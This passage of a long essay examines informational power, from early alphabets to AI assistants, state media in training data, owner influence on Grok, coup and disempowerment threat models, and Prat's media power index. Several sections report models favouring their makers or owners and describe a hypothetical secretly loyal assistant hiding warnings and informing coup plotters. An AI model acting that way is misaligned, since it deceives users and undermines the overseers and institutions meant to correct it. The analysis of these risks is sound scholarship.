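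Semitic peoples outside the old centres borrowed Egypt's simplest signs and developed an alphabet, which the Phoenicians reduced to 22 consonants. The Greeks adapted it by using some letters as vowels. Innis argues that nobody in Greece could build a monopoly of knowledge around a complex script, because the alphabet had so few signs to learn.

Innis relies mainly on the order of events over many centuries, which is weak evidence that a new writing material brought down a king. His own history also gives weapons a large role. Egypt's rulers expelled the Hyksos, who had conquered the country, after adopting horses and light chariots.

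But force had limits too. The Assyrians captured Babylon in 729 BC and destroyed it forty years later because its religion and culture made it hard to govern. Their own capital fell in 612 BC. The Persians were more successful, partly because they let conquered peoples keep their gods.

Open-weight models give outsiders access to knowledge that a few specialists once controlled, much as the alphabet did by removing the need for years of training to read and write. But people still need chips to run the models. Writing also depended on materials, and the Greeks had trouble getting enough papyrus from Egypt.

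### Turning one form of power into another

Domhoff compares power to energy, which can change from one form to another and has no primary form. In medieval Europe, merchants wanted protection and new markets, so they lent kings money for armies. After foot soldiers with spears defeated mounted nobles in several battles between 1302 and 1315, the nobles also turned to the state to protect their land. Wealth thus became military power, which protected and increased wealth.

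Bourdieu places economic capital at the root of the other forms of capital, but says that converting it into them takes work and time. Someone with enough money can buy a machine at once but must then learn to use it or hire people who can. Likewise, a company that buys chips still needs researchers.

He also finds that people who hide a conversion usually risk losing more. Parents can leave a child money openly, with little doubt about what the child will receive. They can pass on education and manners far less visibly, but the child may fail the exams. Gatekeepers face a similar choice. Google can sell labelled advertisements, but it also gained visitors by ranking its own shopping service above its rivals, which was harder for users to notice and led to a heavy fine.

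Turning attention into money seems easier than turning money into attention. Microsoft is one of the world's richest companies, yet Bing remains far behind Google, and most people whom Allcott and colleagues paid to try Bing did not stay with it. This is a problem for any theory that reduces informational power to wealth. Money still matters, since it pays for default placement and improvements that might win users over.

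Informational power may also be harder to pass on than land. Bourdieu cites research by Grassby that found commercial wealth more useful than land for immediate power, but more vulnerable and less suited to founding a dynasty. A company's lead in computing capacity is similarly vulnerable, because its share of capacity shrinks quickly if it stops buying chips.

Information can also make existing threats more effective. Lazar gives the example of a lender whose software disables a car as soon as the borrower misses a payment. Suppose losing the car would cost the borrower £5,000, but without the software the lender tracks down only one defaulter in five. The expected penalty for missing a payment is £1,000. Software that works every time raises that to £5,000 without making the punishment harsher.

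### AI as a separate holder of power

The forms of power differ from the people and institutions that hold them. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, count some AI systems as a fourth holder alongside people, states and enterprises. They describe five kinds of power that any of the four can have:

- **Economic:** allocating or withholding money, labour and other resources.
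- **Epistemic:** controlling data and what passes for fact.
- **Narrative:** shaping how people interpret facts and what they do about them.
- **Authoritative:** getting people to comply because they accept the holder's right to decide.
- **Physical:** using or threatening force, or controlling movement and access.

Some writers consider epistemic and narrative power the most obvious kind of power AI has at present. Epistemic power can also increase the other kinds, for example by guiding investments, government policy or weapons. These links help trace how influence over information spreads, but they do not show that the AI system itself has the power.

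Under Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' test, an AI system is an actor if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. A traffic light nearly passes this test, yet the power over drivers belongs to the authority that installed it. A company can switch off an AI system even if, as these researchers could reply, the system learns from data and behaves in ways that its own developers cannot fully explain.

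One of the paper's examples illustrates the difficulty. In 2020, the UK government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government replaced it with teachers' assessments. The algorithm had a large effect on students, but the government had chosen to use it and could withdraw it. The checks on AI listed in the paper include bans or nationalisation by states and limits that companies set on what systems do.

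The example better supports another of the paper's arguments, that AI's authority is fragile because people and institutions lend it. Unlike a minister, the grading algorithm could not explain a mistake, apologise or promise reform, so its authority disappeared when the government stopped defending it.

Lazar expects power to shift towards AI systems as people come to rely on models that nobody fully understands. Lazar's test for who holds power depends on who effectively controls the system. If a company could no longer correct or stop its model, the case for counting the AI as a separate holder of power would be much stronger than it is for a grading algorithm.

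### Does power now rest on information?

In *Communication power and counterpower in the network society I*, the Spanish sociologist Manuel Castells writes, "In our society, power is communication power." He argues that institutions rarely last long if they rely mainly on repression, so the main struggle is over what people think. In *A Network Theory of Power* (2011), he adds that violence always works together with the meaning people give it.

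This shows that power needs communication, but it needs other things as well. Domhoff notes that until quite recently, an army could carry only enough food for a march of 50 to 60 miles. Military power depended on food, but that does not make it a form of agricultural power.

Cases in which companies with no army constrained governments provide better support. Lazar recounts that during the COVID-19 pandemic, contact-tracing apps worked properly on most phones only if they used a system designed by Google and Apple. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not support the tracing that health workers did by hand. Elected governments did not make that choice, though it may have been the right one. A government might have forced a different design by law, given enough time, so the case shows power over an urgent decision more clearly than lasting power over states.

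The main objection is that AI depends on chips, energy, land and capital. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and investors provide much of AI's funding. Castells similarly described media companies as dependent on financial markets. He also warned that looking for a single source of power is a dead end.

This objection is decisive for computing capacity. Chips are goods that owners can sell and governments can stop at a border, as the United States did with its export controls on China. A shift from material to "computational" power is therefore partly a shift from one kind of material power to another. Albarracin and colleagues partly concede this when they describe attention as both a material and an informational force.

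Dependence on material resources is a weaker objection to treating control of attention and knowledge as a separate form of power. A church needs buildings and money, but owning its building does not give someone its influence over believers. A gatekeeper has power of its own if it can act independently of those who supply its resources. Mann applies a similar standard to science. He agrees that science has greatly increased what people can do together, but denies that it is a major power in its own right, because scientists put their discoveries at the service of others, as they did with nuclear power. This description would fit a laboratory that only sells its research to governments, but it fits a company that runs a search engine or an AI assistant less well, because the company also decides what its users see.

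States can still overrule such a company within their borders. In 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court had X blocked for more than a month, until the company paid its fines and appointed a legal representative in the country. But blocking a platform does not give the state the platform's audience, and many Brazilians moved to Bluesky, a rival network. A government that seizes a data centre gets the chips and perhaps the data, but cannot make people keep using the service or staff keep improving it.

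Control of attention and knowledge is a distinct form of power that neither money nor force can reliably secure. It lets a company with little territory and no army influence people in many countries at once. But its holders still need material resources and, in most places, a state's permission to operate, so information has not replaced material resources as the basis of power. How far a state can control such a company depends partly on where the company's computers, staff and money are. The United States can put pressure on all of these for most of the largest companies, whereas a small country that relies on foreign services may be able to do little more than fine or block the companies that provide them.

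## How control of information could make rule permanent

Brazil's Supreme Court used ordinary legal means to correct a powerful company when it blocked X, and voters can correct a government through an election. Power is entrenched when such means no longer work and nobody can remove or correct those who hold it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the existential risks from AI, alongside human extinction.

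Control of information would have to take a ruler through several steps to get there, and each of them can fail.

| Step | How it can fail | What would show it happening |
|---|---|---|
| Observe people | They hide their views or use channels the ruler cannot read | Security agencies search private messages or assistant conversations without needing a warrant |
| Anticipate opposition | Forecasts of rare events produce many false alarms | Police regularly stop organisers before they have announced anything |
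| Shape what people notice | People trust other sources or their own experience | News or AI answers shift in the ruler's favour after a change of rules or owner |
| Keep opponents from coordinating | They meet in person or switch to another service | Calls to gather disappear while equally critical posts stay up |
| Change the rules that could remove the ruler | Courts, soldiers or the ruling party refuse | The ruler cancels elections or ends term limits, and no institution can reverse it |

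If each step had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, a ruler would complete all five about 33% of the time. The 80% is only an illustration, but it shows why a government that is good at one step may still be far from making its rule permanent. The steps can also interfere with each other. For example, a ruler who deletes every complaint loses a way to learn who is unhappy. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) cites earlier researchers who argue that censorship meant to prevent protest also deprives the government of useful information.

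### Observing people and anticipating opposition

Some governments already act before their opponents do. Guriev and Treisman report that authorities in Russia and Morocco use short detentions to disrupt opposition events, and that surveillance technology has made it easier to identify activists in advance.

A government could learn a lot about people's politics from their conversations with AI assistants. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics to one of six AI systems through small talk. The systems inferred the users' overall ideology, including views the users had not mentioned. A government would need the companies' records, or its own assistant, to use such inferences.

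False alarms are a weaker protection here than they might seem, because a police force that wants to stop one march can detain ten people for a night even if nine of them had no plans to attend.

### Governments that rule through their reputation

Guriev and Treisman argue that many recent dictators survive by convincing the public that they are competent, whereas earlier ones relied on terror. Their data cover leaders who came to power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. Of those who took office in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% for the 1970s group to 16% for the 2000s group. Human rights reporting has improved, so the real decline may be larger.

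In one theory of authoritarian rule, ordinary citizens cannot observe how competent a ruler is. They judge by their living standards, by state propaganda and by what a better-informed elite tells them through independent media. The ruler therefore tries to silence the elite, preferably without anyone noticing. In Singapore, Lee Kuan Yew won over the shareholders of newspaper companies, whose boards then censored the papers. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary withheld state advertising from critical radio stations, which made it easier for its allies to take them over.

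If the theory is right, educated people should notice censorship more than others do. Guriev and Treisman tested this with Gallup surveys from 2006 to 2017, using a university education as a rough sign of belonging to the elite. In countries with a free press, graduates and others were equally likely to say that the media had a lot of freedom. The gap between them grew as actual press freedom fell, reaching almost 8 percentage points in the more heavily censored countries. Graduates also approved of their leaders less than other people did in authoritarian states, but more in well-established democracies.

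These are correlations, and people in a dictatorship may not answer a pollster honestly. But fear could explain the gap only if it affected people without degrees more than graduates, which seems unlikely. The evidence is good for the third step, shaping what people notice, and much weaker for the fifth. A popular ruler can win elections and may meet little resistance to changing the constitution, but the surveys did not test whether managed information makes such changes easier. Xi Jinping's removal of presidential term limits in China, which Guriev and Treisman mention, shows only that a ruler can make such a change.

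### Why free access to news may not be enough

Censorship can last even when people are able to get around it, if few of them seek out forbidden news. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave a random group free tools to get around China's internet censorship for 18 months. Nearly half of these students never used the tools, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites.

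Some students also received four months of encouragement, first newsletters about foreign websites and then news quizzes with small prizes. They went from reading almost none of the Chinese edition of The New York Times to reading it for 5.6 minutes a week, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford University summary of the published study. The summary puts the number of students at roughly 1,400. They kept reading after the prizes stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students later paid for access themselves. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy, and their trust in the government was 21% lower than that of students without this exposure.

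Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated how much they would value uncensored news. Fear of punishment is a less likely explanation, since a few newsletters and quizzes would hardly have removed that fear. Similarly, some Google users changed their minds about Bing after researchers paid them to try it, but just giving users a free choice did not have this effect.

News also spread slowly from student to student. When one student learned of a censored event from foreign news, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. If each informed student had five friends who learned at this rate, each would inform 0.64 others, and the news would stop spreading after reaching about 2.7 people, including the first. With eight such friends, each student would inform slightly more than one other, and the news would keep spreading. In Chen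 and Yang's own simulation, censorship survived when many more students got free access, but not when all of them also got the encouragement.

The students were young, educated and living in the capital, and the experiment measured what they intended to do, not whether they protested. Other studies offer evidence on coordination. Chen and Yang cite work by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, which found that Chinese censors give priority to removing information about collective action. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents 118 million state media articles, cites a study linking exposure to state media with less protest. Governments with strong state media may be better at policing, which could also explain the link. Guriev and Treisman doubt that coordination is always the obstacle to rebellion, since some dictators are popular enough that many citizens do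 not want to rebel.

### How states influence AI answers

A government can influence an assistant directly by regulating it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use AI alignment methods, describes Chinese rules from August 2023 that require AI-generated content to conform to "socialist core values" and ban content that harms the nation's image. It also cites reports of similar efforts in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran.

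States can also influence assistants they do not regulate, because companies train AI models on text from the internet and governments write a lot of it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large public training dataset for passages that overlapped with articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the leader or institution. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so filtering out official websites would miss most of them.

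The researchers then trained a small open-weight model further on such text. After it had trained on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. The researchers could not repeat this experiment on commercial models, so they asked those models the same political questions in Chinese and English. People who compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, without knowing the original language, judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that had nothing to do with China, the figure was about 50%.

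The pattern also appeared outside China. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to give more favorable answers about the government in the local language where the press was less free. This result is a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data their models were trained on. The tests of commercial models date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, has since found that newer models complete phrases from Chinese state media at higher rates, though memorizing a phrase doesn't mean a model's answers will agree with it.

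This could have happened without any government intending it. But now that the effect is public, governments have a reason to publish more free text in the hope that models will learn from it. A reader who distrusts a state newspaper may not recognise its phrasing in an answer from an American assistant.

Companies can also be cautious in ways that help a government. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin when asked in Russian, but only 19% when asked in English. The study does not show that Russia requested these refusals.

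### How owners influence AI answers

The best-documented case of an owner's influence is Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, has changed repeatedly. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports that in 2025 xAI's head of engineering acknowledged a change that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from sources accusing them of spreading misinformation. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had new instructions to assume some media information was biased, after Musk had complained that it was "parroting legacy media".

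The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right*. By 11 July 2025, more than half of the answers had moved to the right. But FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. Grok's owner could therefore change its politics within weeks, though not precisely. Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes brought Grok closer to neutral again.

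An assistant can also favour its owner without being told to. When asked for its views on a controversial subject, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts first. xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with the company or its owner, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The company then instructed Grok to base its answers on independent analysis.

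Later versions still treat users differently. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. OpenAI's GPT agreed with everyone, Google's Gemma refused to take a side, and Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. A company can change this behavior in a new release without telling its users.

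An October 2026 study by Convovo, a research and design studio, covered almost 500 races in the US midterm elections. When required to name one candidate, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% (Сизов, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, 2026). The two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races, which suggests that the influence of assistants is divided for now. The researchers used the API for software developers, while the ordinary apps refused the same question, and only 8% of Americans say they use chatbots for election information. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases (Begeek, *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk*, 2026), so its preference seems to have depended heavily on the sources it found, and the study is poor evidence that Musk chose the result.

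Finke and Casper looked for a subtler bias that could serve any owner. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and scored how favourable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI answered more favourably about their own makers than about the other companies, while models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear sign of this bias. On a scale where 1 means that a model always defends its maker and condemns the rest, xAI's models scored 0.15. No single conversation would reveal a bias of this size, and the researchers cannot tell whether the companies intended it.

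### Losing influence without a seizure of power

The steps in the table assume a ruler who wants to stay in power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens could lose their influence even if nobody plans it. Governments and companies respond to people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond.

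In public debate today, people write most of what others read, decide what is worth passing on, and resist ideas that harm them. If AI systems did most of the writing and selecting, ideas could spread because they suited those systems or their operators, and people's objections would matter less. Finke and Casper cite an estimate that AI had written at least part of 9% of online news articles. By that estimate, AI has begun to do some of the writing, but a reporter who drafts with AI may still decide what the article argues.

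*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a similar route, in which people hand over one decision at a time. Each handover may be sensible because the AI system does the job better, yet together they can weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. Officials would keep their formal authority but lose the practical ability to use it. However, people often delegate decisions without losing control, as long as they can take them back. A clear sign of lost control would be a government or parliament that tries to reverse an AI-supported decision and finds that it no longer has the staff or information to do so.

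### AI-enabled coups

A sudden seizure of power is a different danger. Would-be dictators have always needed many people's cooperation, and soldiers and officials can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that replacing those people with AI systems would remove this check. They are most concerned about AI systems built to be loyal to a leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful AI abilities.

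Coup plotters have traditionally seized broadcasting stations early, because soldiers tend to join the side they expect to win. An AI assistant that was secretly loyal to the plotters and widely used by officials could help less visibly, by leaving warnings out of its summaries or telling the plotters which officials had become suspicious. A group with exclusive access to a much better AI model could use it to forecast who would resist.

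No known model has such a loyalty. The bias that Finke and Casper found is far milder, because going easy on a company's billing errors is much less serious than helping its owner overthrow a government. Their method could still be useful, since it detects favouritism by comparing how a model treats one party with how it treats others in the same situation. It would probably miss a loyalty that stayed hidden until the coup.

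### Force, rival sources and time

Even the governments that rely most on controlling information still use force. In Guriev and Treisman's data, 74% of dictators who took office in the 2000s faced allegations of torturing dissidents. After the attempted coup of 2016, Turkey's government detained tens of thousands of people. Managing information also costs money. *A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) models propaganda, censorship, police and payments to the elite as things a ruler has to invest in. AI could make propaganda and censorship cheaper, but it would do less to help a ruler pay soldiers.

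People also learn about their government from their own lives. A worker who has lost a job can tell that the economy is doing badly without reading a newspaper. In the model in Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive*, an incompetent dictator survives only if economic shocks are not too large.

Rival sources are hard to eliminate completely, and sometimes one is enough to undermine a ruler. Peru's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, paid television stations millions of dollars for favourable coverage. In September 2000, a small cable channel broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman, and President Alberto Fujimori was out of office about two months later. Open-weight models could give people an assistant that no government or owner controls, but the Beijing experiment suggests that many people would not look for one. Models trained on the same state media may also share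 some of its slant.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that AI can concentrate power, but write that "concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment". Someone who predicts either also has to explain why courts, elections, rivals and other means of correction would fail. Disempowerment is permanent only if no realistic way of restoring people's influence remains, so a regime lasting fifty years is not enough to establish it.

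Control of information could make a regime last much longer without making its rule permanent. A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year has an 8% chance of lasting fifty years. If control of information cuts the yearly risk to 1%, that chance rises to 61%. Fifty years of such rule would be a disaster for two generations, but at that yearly risk the regime would have less than a 1% chance of lasting five hundred years. For rule to become permanent, the yearly risk would have to keep falling towards zero.

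Guriev and Treisman expect the opposite in countries that keep developing. Growth requires educated workers, and as their number rises, silencing them becomes too expensive. Taiwan went from open dictatorship to informational autocracy and then to democracy in the 1990s. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues matters most here, because if AI systems could do the work of engineers, managers and civil servants, a ruler could have growth without a large educated class, and this pressure on the ruler would weaken. A sign of this would be a country whose economy kept growing for years while its universities and independent media shrank.

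## Ways to measure informational power

The usual economic figures are poor measures of whether informational power is becoming more concentrated. Revenue is misleading because a film-streaming service can earn billions without informing anyone about politics, while a free news site with little income may inform millions. Market share is hard to measure because, as with search, it is unclear what counts as part of the market when people get news from television, newspapers and phones on the same day.

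Competition regulators often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. *Media Power* (Prat, 2015) cites scores of 545 for American radio, 253 for television stations and 191 for daily newspapers, all well below the 1,500 under which the US Department of Justice classed an industry as unconcentrated. Yet an influential book by Ben Bagdikian argued that five companies dominated the American media.

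Prat objects that these markets are both too broad and too narrow. The television market includes a lot of entertainment, but it leaves out the newspapers and websites that could correct what viewers hear on the news. In 2003, the US Federal Communications Commission tried to combine the platforms in a single index. It gave each platform a weight, such as 33.8% for broadcast television and 20.2% for newspapers, and counted every outlet on a platform equally, however small its audience. A court struck the index down for "irrational assumptions and inconsistencies".

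A regulator measuring informational power has to know which sources each person uses, because audience figures for each outlet don't show how much the audiences overlap. Kennedy and Prat, in *Where do people get their news?*, imagine a country of 15 million voters where a newspaper, a television channel and a website each have an audience of 5 million. Every voter might follow exactly one of them, or the same 5 million might follow all three while the other 10 million follow none.

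### Attention share

A source's attention share is its share of each person's information diet, averaged across people. A source gets all of a person's attention if they use nothing else, half if they use one other source, a third if they use two others, and none if they don't use it.

Suppose a population has three equal groups. One uses only source X, one uses X and Y, and one uses X, Y and Z. The attention share of X is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 0.61. For Y it is (0 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 0.28, and for Z it is (0 + 0 + 1/3)/3, or 0.11.

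| Source | People reached | Share of all uses | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 50% | 0.61 |
| Y | 67% | 33% | 0.28 |
| Z | 33% | 17% | 0.11 |

Everyone who uses Y also uses X, but a third of the population hears only from X. Attention share reflects this, while reach counts only the users of each source and so makes Y look two thirds as important as X.

The calculation assumes that people divide their attention equally among their sources. Someone who watches an hour of television news and glances at one headline on a phone counts as giving half their attention to each. Data on how many minutes people spend with each source would solve this problem, but few surveys collect it. The result also depends on what counts as one source. If Y's owner split it into two brands and the middle group followed both, the owner would seem to have two thirds of that group's attention instead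 of half, even if people read the same articles as before.

### The media power index

Prat uses attention share to calculate the largest electoral defeat that a media owner could turn into a victory. His model has two candidates, A and B. A share σ of honest news items favours B, and each voter remembers one item and votes for the candidate it favours. If all media are honest, B gets a share σ of the votes.

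Now suppose an owner with attention share a publishes only items that favour A. On average, a voter's one remembered item comes from an honest outlet with probability 1 − a, so B's share of the vote falls to (1 − a)σ. The owner can defeat B as long as this is below one half. The strongest B that the owner can hold to a draw therefore has

σ̄ = 1 / (2(1 − a))

With honest reporting, this candidate would have won by σ̄ − (1 − σ̄), or 2σ̄ − 1. That margin is the media power index:

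Π = min(1, a/(1 − a))

In the example, Z has a power of 0.125, so it could turn a 56–44 defeat for its candidate into a draw. Y has a power of 0.38 and could do the same for a 69–31 defeat. X has more than half of all attention, so its power is 1 and it could get anybody elected.

These results assume that the owner cares only about this election, will sacrifice profit and reputation to win it, and faces no other owner pushing in the opposite direction. They also assume that voters take the owner's outlets to be honest, cannot tell how much those outlets leave out, and never switch to another source. However, Prat cites evidence that a minority of Italian viewers did change channels when Silvio Berlusconi was in power. If voters fully understood the owner's motives, they would ignore the biased outlets, and the owner would have no influence unless he controlled every source. The index is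 therefore an upper bound on influence and does not estimate what an owner actually achieves.

The bound can be higher if voters remember more. Suppose 60% of honest items favour B, and a reader follows four outlets, one of which is biased. The share of items favouring A is then 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25, or 55%. A reader who remembers one item has a 55% chance of voting for A, but one who tallies hundreds of items will almost certainly vote for A. The second reader will reliably vote for B only if more than two thirds of honest items favour B. Prat's full worst-case index uses, for each group of voters, the memory that most benefits the owner. For American media, its values were about twice those from the simple formula, but the ranking of companies was almost identical.

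Prat used a 2012 telephone survey of about 3,000 Americans to calculate a simple index of 0.22 for News Corp, which then owned Fox News and The Wall Street Journal. Comcast scored 0.15 and Time Warner 0.12. A company that could overturn a 22-point defeat could have decided almost any US presidential election.

The figures become far smaller when only some voters are naive. If their share of the electorate is ν, the index becomes

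π = νa / (1 − νa)

To estimate ν, Prat used a study by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, who found that the arrival of Fox News on local cable raised the Republican vote in 2000 by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. A gain of 0.7 points for one party closes a gap of 1.4. Given Fox's attention share of 0.163, this implies that about 8.5% of voters are naive. News Corp would then have had roughly a 9% chance of being able to swing a presidential election, judging by the margins of the previous 50 years.

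This calibration is shaky, because another study that Prat cites implies about six times as much power for Fox News, while studies of newspapers found effects close to zero. The index is more reliable for ranking companies than for estimating how many votes any of them could change.

### News habits in 36 countries

Kennedy and Prat calculated attention shares from an online survey of 72,302 people in 36 countries, which the polling firm YouGov carried out for the Reuters Institute in early 2017. Much has changed since then, but the results show what can be learned from attention shares.

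In the average country, the leading news organisation had an attention share of about 12%. Of the 88 organisations that ranked in the top three somewhere, 72 were mainly television broadcasters, 12 were mainly print publishers and only four were mainly internet companies. Facebook was the most successful of the internet companies, ranking in the top three in 14 countries. In the United States, it reached more people than News Corp (52% against 46%) but had a smaller attention share (5.8% against 10.4%), because its users got news from more other sources.

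An HHI measures concentration across a whole market, so it can hide one large organisation among many small ones. Kennedy and Prat calculate an HHI from attention shares of 1,268 for the United Kingdom and 317 for the United States, both too low to have concerned a competition regulator. But the BBC had an attention share of 25% and a maximum power of 0.34. Only about 8% of British voters would have had to be naive for the BBC to move 1% of the vote.

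The index also gives an independent broadcaster the same score as one that takes orders from a government. Kennedy and Prat found that public broadcasters with larger attention shares tended to be more independent, perhaps because people avoid those they consider biased. Italy's RAI was an exception, with a large audience and a history of political interference.

Poorer people relied on fewer sources. The researchers' statistical model predicts about ten sources for a man with a high income and a graduate degree, and about six for a woman with a low income and no degree. This matters for power because each source gets a larger share of a person's attention when that person uses few sources. An outlet that serves poorer people can therefore have a larger attention share than another outlet with an equally large audience.

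Among countries with high internet use, those with more unequal incomes tended to have more unequal news diets. About 12% of respondents in the United Kingdom and 9% in the United States used at most one news source, compared with 4% in Sweden and 2% in Finland. This is only a correlation, and it was weak in countries with less internet access. People who use one good newspaper may also know more than people who skim ten websites. But the survey left out anyone who had seen no news for a month, so it probably understates how many people are poorly informed.

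The survey method makes a large difference to the power index. The BBC scored 0.34 in the online survey but 0.65 in face-to-face interviews by Ofcom, the British media regulator, in 2016. Its reach was almost the same in both, so most of the gap must come from the number of other sources people reported. Online volunteers follow the news more closely than the public does, and a longer list of outlets may prompt people to tick more of them.

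### Social media and AI assistants

Newer surveys cover social media and AI but usually report reach. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 54% of people got news from social media and video networks, compared with 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own websites and apps. Facebook reached 43%, YouTube 34%, Instagram 26% and TikTok 20%.

These figures put the combined attention share of social media and video networks between 12% and 54%. The share is at least 12% because they were the only news source for 12% of people, and it cannot exceed their reach, which was 54%. This range is wide, and several companies divide the total. But the proportion of people who used no other kind of source doubled from 6% in 2020, which suggests that the television companies' lead in 2017 is a poor guide to the present.

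AI chatbots reached 10% of people for news, so their combined attention share was at most 10% and probably much lower. If a typical user also had six other sources and gave each source equal attention, it would be about 1.4%.

A measure of how concentrated someone's attention is depends on whether the assistant or the outlets it summarises count as the source. Suppose someone gets all their news from one assistant, which draws equally on ten newspapers. If the assistant is the source, it has all of this person's attention, and they are as dependent on one source as anyone can be. If the newspapers are the sources, each has a tenth of the person's attention, and the same person seems to use an unusually varied set of sources.

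Prat faced a milder version of this problem with news aggregators such as Google News, which mainly display other publishers' articles. He counted them as independent sources because whoever runs one can change its algorithm to favour certain news. The argument is stronger for assistants, which rewrite what they find and whose users rarely open the cited pages. But counting assistants this way gives no weight to the outlets, and a newspaper that misreports an event can mislead every assistant that relies on it. Assistants can also repeat state propaganda from their training data without citing anything.

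The most sensible solution is to calculate both figures without adding them together. The assistant's figure measures how much its operator could change by selecting differently, and each newspaper's figure measures how much the newspaper could change by reporting differently. Both can be large for the same reader, because either the operator or the newspaper could mislead them. Surveys can supply the assistant's figure, but the newspapers' figures also require records of which sources the answers used, and the companies hold most of these records.

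### Push and pull

Attention share describes where people's attention goes, but not whether they wanted it to go there. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose measuring attentional agency, the ability to direct one's attention according to one's own goals. They distinguish the user from an "advocate", such as an advertiser or influencer, who wants the user to see something. A platform arranges its items to maximise

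λU + (1 − λ)V

where U is the value of the arrangement to the user, V is its value to the advocate, and λ is the weight the platform gives the user. The two measures are

pull = U(λ)/U(1) and push = V(λ)/V(0)

Pull is the value the user gets as a fraction of what they would get if the platform served only them. Push is the same fraction for the advocate.

Suppose a page has two positions, and the lower one gets half as much attention. A reader values an article at 10 and an advertisement at 2, while the advertiser values the advertisement at 10 and the article at 0. With the article on top, the reader gets 10 + 1 = 11 and the advertiser gets 5. With the advertisement on top, the reader gets 2 + 5 = 7 and the advertiser gets 10. Moving the advertisement up therefore raises push from 0.5 to 1 and lowers pull from 1 to 0.64. If the reader had been looking for exactly what the advertiser sells,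 both could have been 1 at once.

On social media, people often switch between being users and advocates, so push can also measure how well ordinary people reach others. High push is not always bad. For example, Wojtowicz and colleagues count an assistant's refusal to explain how to build a weapon as push on behalf of the public.

Both measures can be misleading because they are fractions of what the platform could deliver. Suppose a better AI model raises the most a platform could give a user from 10 to 15, while what it does give rises from 7 to 9. The user is better off, but pull falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A platform that knows almost nothing about its users could also score a perfect 1 by giving them the little it can.

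A harder problem is that the platform itself estimates what users value, usually from their behaviour, so a feed full of posts that people cannot stop reading and later regret could score high on pull. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that what people attend to can differ sharply from what is good for them. They want platforms to publish both measures, including for groups defined by age or race, but have not measured either on a real platform. Outsiders would need a separate test of what users value, such as asking them the next day what they were glad to have seen.

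### Comparing the measures

No single measure covers all of informational power. Among those in the table, performative power measures a platform's effect on behaviour, empowerment measures the options open to someone, and ownership of computing capacity shows who has the means to run AI.

| Measure | Data needed | What it misses | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, market share or ordinary HHI | Accounts or sales in a defined market | Free services and overlapping audiences | Argue for a wider market |
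| Reach | Number of users | How many other sources those users have | Count brief or accidental visits |
| Attention share | Each person's sources, ideally with minutes | Whether people believe what they see | Hide common ownership of several brands |
| Media power index | Attention shares and an estimate of naive voters | Rivals' replies, switching and actual intentions | Choose a convenient share of naive voters |
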